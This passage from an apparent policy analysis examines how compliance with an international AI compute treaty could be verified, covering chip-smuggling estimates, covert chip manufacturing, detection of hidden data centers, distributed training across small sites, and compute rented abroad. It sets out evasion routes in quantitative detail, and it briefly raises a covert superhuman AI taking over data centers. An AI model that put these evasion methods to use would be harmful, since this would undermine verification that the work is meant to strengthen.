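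Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. They report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

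Epoch AI did not trace these chips individually. It started from Nvidia's revenue and analysts' estimates of what each large customer bought, then adjusted the shares to fit Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. This method shows who probably bought the chips, but not where they are now. Its errors can also be as large as the stock in question. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it counted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is therefore a judgment, and probably not a safe one, since a state could also hide chips that Epoch AI attributes to a well-known company.

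Governments with access to company records could do much better. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would lead to the rest.

Those records are most reliable about the first buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers. The buyer's name may also not reveal who owns the company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners.

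If each party had to list every chip by serial number, inspectors could compare the list with the manufacturer's. A missing number would point to a particular chip and its last known holder, whereas a revenue estimate can reveal only a shortfall. The party might claim that the chip had broken. If a party with two million chips falsely wrote off 3 percent as scrap, it could hide 60,000, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips.

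An American project would have far more chips to draw on than a Chinese one, though the public debate is mostly about Chinese cheating. Withholding 1 percent of what the five largest American companies owned at the end of 2025 would yield over 140,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 11,000 for 1 percent of China's known stock. To check for withheld American chips, China would also have to rely on sales records that American companies keep.

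### New chips diverted on the way

Diversion is the best documented of the three routes, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

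Epoch made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled to China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it collected cases from 2024 and 2025 in court documents and press investigations. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 percent of that.

In the larger case, the US Department of Justice accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly claims only that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch considers it possible that none of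 the missing 50,000 went to China.

Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this guess. If every allegation were true, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent, and 2.8 million at 10 percent. With a discount for allegations that may be false or overstated, this part of the model has a median of about 530,000.

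To estimate from the other end, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers, that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they would be expected to overlap anyway.

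Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's total is higher, mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer and faster chips. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

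Very little of this appears in public trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low.

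Smugglers have often needed only simple tricks. Chinese dealers described using shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

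The Megaspeed case suggests that comparing imports with installed chips can work, as long as someone does it repeatedly. To make this easier, CNAS proposes requiring owners to notify the US government whenever they export or transfer a controlled chip, and having chip designers add software that lets an owner periodically prove a chip is not in China. Under an agreement, the same software could show that a chip is still in its declared building, and a chip that stopped responding would prompt a search. However, a state able to break the chip's security could fake the response.

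Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) mentions a report that the US government believed DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but was unsure how it had obtained them.

The smuggling figures don't show how many chips would go undeclared under an agreement. The smugglers were hiding chips from the United States, and reselling them is legal in China, so many of the current owners might declare them if the Chinese government told them to. But if the government wanted to hide chips, these would be the safest ones to choose, because American sales records don't connect them to China.

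Smugglers would also face different controls under an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building, and refusing transfers outside that system by default. They think this would still work if a violation needed only a few chips, although small thefts in transit would then matter more.

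### Secret manufacturing

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, because it would be too large and complex. The supply chain also has very few participants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory.

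The verifier can check one company's count against another's. If memory makers deliver enough for a million AI chips and packaging plants report only 950,000 finished ones, someone has to account for the memory meant for the other 50,000. MIRI's post on covert projects suggests installing cameras in the factories and having inspectors count components at each stage of production, including discarded defective ones. If monitoring failed, the parties could halt production.

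If a violation needed less computing, simpler chips would be enough, and a secret factory to make them would be more feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips. MIRI mentions in its post that a project could buy many gaming chips and modify them, but considers this easy to detect.

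China's own chip industry complicates this accounting. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Its output is small by world standards. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts it at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.96 million for Nvidia. But at that rate Huawei would ship over 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for a substantial covert project.

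An American verifier can start from American and Taiwanese records for Nvidia's chips, but the records for Huawei's chips belong to the party under inspection. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Watching ASML doesn't help much either, because export controls keep its EUV machines out of China, and SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei, has had to work without them.

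China would therefore have little need for a secret factory. It could underreport the output of a known one, for example by declaring working chips defective. If inspectors misjudged the share of working chips by 10 percent, China could hide about 50,000 H100-equivalents a year at Huawei's 2025 production rate. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the chips inside the factory.

Plan A would put auditors from both countries in the chip factories, including SMIC's. Alexander calls control of the chip supply "easy" because all the relevant companies are in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. That seems plausible for chips made after the auditors arrive, but it doesn't cover chips that China made and stored in the year before, when only China was counting. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement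 at home.

### Comparing the estimates

Plan A considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before an agreement with the United States. It estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing when the agreement begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It considers this range 80 percent likely to contain the true figure. In MIRI's post, one author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the draft treaty's controls, but adds that nobody knows.

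| Source | What it estimates | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases, scaled up by a guessed detection rate, and a model of dealers |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Left unaccounted for worldwide | About 1 million | Subtraction from Epoch's ownership estimates, then judgment |
| Plan A | Diverted by China before a deal in 2029 | 200,000 to 2.8 million | The authors' model, applied to a world stock of 200 million |
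| MIRI's post | Missed by the draft treaty's controls | 10,000 to 500,000 | One author's guess |

The estimates of hidden chips all depend on judgments about things nobody has observed, such as how much smuggling goes unnoticed or how competent a future government would be. The world total is based on real revenue figures, but it isn't a measurement either. The closest thing to a measurement is Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites, which covers only one company.

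The ranges overlap, but they refer to different years. Epoch's median of 660,000 chips is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. In Plan A's scenario, the world has ten times as much AI computing by the start of 2029, so the same chips would make up about 0.3 percent of it. If they still worked and China declared none of them, past smuggling alone would put China within Plan A's range.

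### How far a covert project could get

In the branch of Plan A's scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/400 of the world's stock. About half of the world's stock goes to AI research and development, so the legal effort has roughly 200 times as much computing power as the covert one.

In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team defends the estimate of slow progress, arguing that even a competent covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The project also couldn't easily use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would watch what those systems do. The team's best guess is a 10 percent chance that such a project would build AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being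 found. The team sees a much larger risk, about 50 percent, that the deal will collapse or be seriously weakened. Alexander reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

Plan A also lets legal developers add chips while limiting new algorithms, because a covert project can copy a leaked algorithm but not a chip. This is meant to keep the covert project behind. Chip production has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A hidden stock that can't grow would therefore soon become a much smaller share of the total.

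Under a halt like the one in the draft treaty, the hidden chips would keep their relative value for longer. They would also be powerful enough to break the treaty's limits almost at once. At full speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's absolute limit for new training, in

10²⁴ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

Even 10,000 chips, the bottom of the MIRI author's range, would need only 28 hours. 500,000 is about three-quarters of the 660,000 that Epoch AI considers comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. A covert project with 500,000 chips could run a serious research program, whatever its share of the world total.

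Hidden chips wear out, so the unmonitored stock should shrink over time, according to MIRI's post, though its author knows of no good estimates of how fast. Some critics of Plan A think most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would have to keep many of its chips switched off as spares or find a new supply.

Several objections to the slow forecast concern algorithms. Plan A's full publicity would give the covert project much of the legal world's research, and more efficient methods would make its shortage of chips matter less. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after about three years the project could match the leading laboratories' earlier results with a thirtieth of the computing they had. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, this would take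 more than eight years. Plan A's restrictions should slow these gains, but the forecast then depends on the restrictions working.

A sudden breakthrough would upset the forecast more. One critic assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. If the project found a method as efficient as the brain, 500,000 H100-equivalents could run hundreds of thousands of human-level minds. A member of the Plan A team replies in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That history is reasonable evidence about what human researchers can find, but it is weaker evidence about a project with many capable AI researchers.

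Another objection is that Plan A leaves the world with enormous legal data centers and many robots, which a smarter AI built in secret could try to take over. If the world had stopped making AI chips, there would be less for that AI to seize.

The main worry in Plan A is starting late. One of its authors writes that things look very good if the agreement begins a year before AI systems can fully automate coding, but that covert projects become much more worrying if it begins later. A covert project that starts late can run capable AI researchers on its hidden chips from the first day, without first having to develop them in secret. The scenario's agreement takes effect in 2029, but the company leaders IFP cites expected AI to fully automate AI research by 2028.

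## Finding hidden data centers

Undeclared chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. A large cluster uses as much power as a town and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it is hard to hide. A small one can pass for an ordinary business, which gives a covert project a reason to split its chips among many sites.

### How the physical signs fade

Cooling equipment is usually what sets a data center apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how it changes as a cluster shrinks.

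| H100-equivalents | Power used by the computers | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment looks too big for a building that size. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

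Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. This threshold is based on a single open study, in which an automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

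A state can also hide or weaken other signs of a data center. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask, but they note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Drones and aircraft capture more detail than satellites, but only of the building's exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

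Network traffic reveals little, because most of the data exchanged during training stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

Construction leaves more evidence, and Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centers holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips. However, it looked only for large data centers, and most of their owners weren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively conceals its sites might be able to hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in Plan A's scenario, would need 50 sites to keep each one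 at the satellite limit of 10,000.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centers. They also expect a site's size to become a poor guide to what it can do, because distributed training could let many data centers work together as one.

### Splitting a training run among small sites

Distributed training applies the low-communication methods described earlier to machines in different buildings. Each site trains its own copy of the model, often for about 20 steps at a time, and the sites average their changes before continuing.

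Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far an evader could get this way. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft treaty allows outside registered facilities, and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The project has about two years. A longer run would make little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. The longest run worth starting is

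T = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

At recent rates of progress, T is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending. As continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, so T would be about two years.

| Training run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
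| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

Distributing a training run wastes a lot of computing. The 10²⁵ run is only 37 percent as efficient as it would be in a single cluster, so the same chips take 2.7 times as long. Most of the waste occurs because copies of the model drift apart as they train on different data, and averaging many different copies gives a worse model. Compressing the updates lowers efficiency by only about 1 percent.

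Small sites also have little memory, so they can hold only a fairly small model, which the project has to train on far more data than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁵ run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned central run of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

These estimates are most reliable for small projects. Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about half the computing that the draft treaty allows. A two-site run at the treaty's limit is therefore close to what developers have already done, but estimates for runs with thousands of sites extrapolate far beyond the existing evidence.

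Slower internet connections would make such a project more expensive. The 10²⁵ run would cost $13 million at one gigabit per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But capping speeds that low would affect everyone, since the average US connection downloads at 310 megabits per second. Monitoring traffic wouldn't help much either, according to Rahman, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can disguise its traffic pattern.

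Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips compute about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so a site using them can train a larger model. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly half. Matching the quality of the original model would take about five times as many sites, which would give inspectors more places to find.

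A project that only runs AI researchers can spread across sites more easily, because a site with 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example and run it on its own.

### A small site on its own meter

Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider a steady load of 100 kilowatts distinctive, because many businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work use that much. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful, based on US data on how much electricity buildings use and how steadily.

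Parshall starts with 16 H100s. Each chip, with its share of the server, uses about one kilowatt in practice, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent:

16 × 1 kilowatt × 1.6 ≈ 26 kilowatts

An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site needs as much electricity as about 20 homes. It would take up at least half the capacity of a typical neighborhood transformer and need extra air conditioning all year, which makes an ordinary house a very unlikely location. An air-cooled server with Nvidia's newer, more efficient B200 chips would need somewhat less electricity, about 18 kilowatts, for the same computing power.

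A commercial building would be less conspicuous, but only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of these use much more power by day than at night. Their load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, is typically around 0.5, while an AI cluster's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

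If that share held for all of the roughly 490,000 US buildings of this size, about 3,700 would need a visit. Inspectors could visit that many, but the sample is mostly university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different. About 85 percent of US commercial meters already record the necessary data. A project could look more like an ordinary business by computing only half the time, but it would then need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

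Utilities could also search further up the grid, on the lines that leave their substations. Training uses power in regular pulses, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall studied. Parshall added recordings of these jobs to real measurements from two research campuses. The detector found the pulse in almost every hour when a 16-chip site drew all its power from one of a line's three wires, but the background mostly hid the pulse when the site spread its load evenly over all three.

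The detector was set to allow about one false alarm per line per day. Across the roughly 200,000 such lines in the United States, that would produce six million false alarms a month, so the method isn't ready for a national search. The tests also need independent checking because AI wrote the appendices that describe them, as Parshall discloses.

### Electricity theft in British Columbia

Utilities have already found many hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical site used 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting, which would put the number of sites at 3,000 to 4,800.

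The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and analyzed data from customers and transformers. It later began comparing the electricity entering each line with the total on the customers' meters. If a line receives 1,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters record 940, and the wires should lose 30, the remaining 30 are probably going to someone who isn't paying. BC Hydro credits its smart-meter program with reducing theft by more than 80 percent.

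Comparing whole lines explains only part of the drop in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro didn't begin adding the line measurements to its search until October 2014. The method also finds only electricity that nobody pays for. A covert AI project that pays its bills leaves no gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity billed, so inspectors would have to notice something unusual on its meter.

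Utilities also look for unusual customers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would use. But almost all the cases Parshall collected, from nine countries, involved theft or businesses run on household accounts, so the utilities had their own reasons to investigate. A regulator would have to order utilities to search for AI sites that pay their bills.

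### Random inspections

A project can hide its electricity use by putting its chips inside a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes nobody would notice the chips if the host used at least five times as much power as they did. By that standard, about 235,000 US sites could hide a 16-chip cluster. Fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048 chips, which need 3.3 megawatts, and only about 50, such as refineries and steel mills, could hide 20,000.

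Because the meter can't show which hosts have hidden chips, inspectors would have to visit some at random. Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number that the project uses, and k the number of visits. Each hidden site has a k/N chance of being visited. If a visit to the right place finds the chips with probability d, the chance that all S sites escape is about

(1 − d × k/N)^S

To find at least one site with probability g, the inspectors therefore need

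k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Parshall estimates that it would need 131 sites of 16 chips for two years, with connections of one gigabit per second. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site and never overlook hidden chips, they need

k = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300 visits

or about 2,650 a year. They would visit only 2.3 percent of the possible hosts. One discovery would expose the violation, although Rahman notes that some training methods could carry on without the lost site.

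| Training run, in FLOP | 16-chip sites | Visits a year if none miss | Visits a year if half miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year. Parshall says the burden would be similar in many scenarios, though most of the individual cases need far fewer visits. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. Rahman estimates 4,706 sites for a 10²⁶ run, partly because the estimate assumes slower connections. With that many sites, the formula gives only about 75 visits a year.

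The numbers in the table are for inspectors who know how large the hidden sites are. Otherwise, inspectors have to check hosts of every size, which raises the total to about 6,700 visits a year for a 10²⁶ run and 40,000 for a 10²⁵ run.

The table is also based on the assumption that electricity data would reveal every cluster in a host that uses less than five times as much power as the chips. Parshall tested a simple version of this check, which flagged any lasting rise of at least 20 percent in monthly electricity use. It missed 17 to 26 percent of clusters in such hosts. Accounting for these misses roughly doubles the number of visits needed. If half the visits to the right place also failed to find the cluster, inspectors would need about four times the original number, or about 10,600 a year for the 10²⁶ run.

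The approach works much less well near the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the range Parshall covers. Rahman estimates that a run of that size needs only two sites. By the same formula, inspectors would then have to make over 90,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total, even if they never missed anything.

### Underwater data centers

A state could also try to hide its chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts and might consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods. Microsoft's best-known underwater test, off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, used only 0.24 megawatts and had no AI chips of this kind.

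Powering and cooling an underwater cluster would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry larger loads and seawater cools the pods cheaply. Repairs would be much harder. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour. Some interruptions need no repair, but technicians often have to clean or reconnect cables by hand. The cluster would need many spare chips and connections, and would probably still train more slowly.

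Once the cluster was running, its heat would be difficult to see from above. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water as

heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

For 200 megawatts spread across 100 meters, mixed through 10 meters of water and carried away at 0.17 meters per second, this gives

200 × 10⁶ ÷ (4 × 10⁶ × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C

Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about that much. In a calm lake or sheltered inlet, the warming could reach 0.7 to 2.4 °C and be easier to detect.

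Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a data center's electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. They would usually have to be placed inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so inspectors would probably need sonar images to confirm what they had found.

An undersea cluster would be easier to detect during construction. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. This wouldn't help if the state finished building before monitoring began, though repair ships might still reveal the site.

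Teague and colleagues consider it unlikely that chips would be hidden underwater, because hiding them on land is easier. In a mine, technicians can reach the machines, and the digging looks like ordinary mining. An industrial building is easier still, since trucks and workers arriving there attract no attention.

### Private evaders and states

When the evader is a private company, the verifier can work with a government that has access to meters, purchase records and buildings. Parshall's method assumes such cooperation. Rahman expects a private company in a market economy to struggle to hide chip purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A state can hide its purchases and falsify its records, and Rahman's ratings of six countermeasures reflect this.

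| Countermeasure | Effect on a private evader | Effect on a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

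Rahman recommends the first four. The ratings are judgments, and location checks would need features that current chips lack.

Even a government that wants to find hidden computers may miss many of them. In June 2021, as part of a national crackdown, China's Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 cryptocurrency mines that its grid company had identified. Data from the University of Cambridge showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China that August, but put the country at 22 percent of the world total in September. Cambridge took this as a sign of significant underground mining.

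If the state is the evader, a foreign verifier can't rely on its electricity data. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or installing separate measuring devices. They point out that a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where a large flow of electricity looks normal. Parshall's study leaves out off-grid power. A US factory that generates its own electricity has to report its output, so a diversion of 32 megawatts could leave a gap in the records. However, a government could alter those records.

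Inspectors can use satellite images without the state's permission, so satellites are useful for finding large sites and watching construction. Small sites are much harder to find. Random inspections work only if the list of buildings that could hold chips includes the ones that do. If the state supplies the list and leaves those buildings out, extra visits won't help unless inspectors can add sites themselves.

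## Work moved to other countries and contractors

A party can have restricted research done abroad instead of hiding it in a building at home. It can send the work to a country outside the agreement, rent chips from a foreign cloud provider, or use an overseas subsidiary or contractor. The logs in its own data centers stay accurate, and inspectors could search every building in the country without finding the research.

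The risk of discovery depends mostly on who is in a position to notice.

| Arrangement | Who would have to notice | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| A company rents chips from a foreign cloud provider | The provider | The customer's identity and owners, payments, computing used |
| A foreign data center buys chips for an undisclosed client | The host government | Imports, company filings, electricity use |
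| A subsidiary or contractor does the research | The party's own auditors | Contracts, invoices, staff travel |
| A non-party state does the research and shares the results | Nobody with a duty to look | Chip sales and whatever intelligence services learn |

In the last arrangement, a few pages describing a new training method may be all that crosses the border.

The best recent evidence comes from American export controls, which were meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. The companies responded by using the chips in other countries.

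### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

For years, US export controls covered shipping an advanced chip to China, but generally not renting a Chinese company access to one in another country. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department did not count cloud computing as an export.

Chinese companies made heavy use of computing in other countries. In 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected press reports of the largest cases. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reportedly arranged for the provider Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Before the deal, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware. At their rated speed, the new chips would equal roughly 80,000 H100s.

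According to the committee, Chinese companies train their best models abroad and use domestic chips mostly for less demanding inference. An evader under an agreement would want the same division, because its logs at home would show only permitted inference. But these companies had little reason to hide the work, so the cases show how much can move abroad, not how well a party could conceal it.

In a smaller case, a company tried harder to avoid attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four of its engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to take the trained model home. It had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as checks on customers tightened, it set up a Malaysian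 company with local directors.

If each server held eight chips about as fast as an H100, the 300 servers could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for new training, in under five days at full speed. Carrying the data by hand also kept it off the international network links that a verifier might watch. The provider could still see how much computing its customer used, but it had to check who was behind the local directors to learn who the customer was.

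### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. It also finds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Company filings contained some of the warning signs. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. The same two people were the only listed officers of both Megaspeed and its parent company.

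American officials noticed fairly early. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That same month, American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

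The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until November 2026, 17 months after the visit. The delay seems to have been partly political. AsiaOne's *Singapore, US agree to keep discussing Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary said four other parts of the government had wanted the listing for months, but Commerce had not. A covert project planned to last two years could have done most of its work in that time.

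Nobody has publicly proved a violation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place, and it found no report of criminal charges. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a suspicion that the company sold Chinese customers remote access to its chips. If it did, a count of the chips in its buildings could be correct even while forbidden customers used them from abroad.

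Singapore's role was limited because it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police looked for breaches of Singaporean law, such as false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over those declarations, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. If Singapore belonged to an AI agreement, it would have its own duty to find out who was using the chips.

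### American rules on remote access

Congress has considered restricting this kind of renting through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled chips and penalize violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, a month after two senators introduced a companion bill. The act was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

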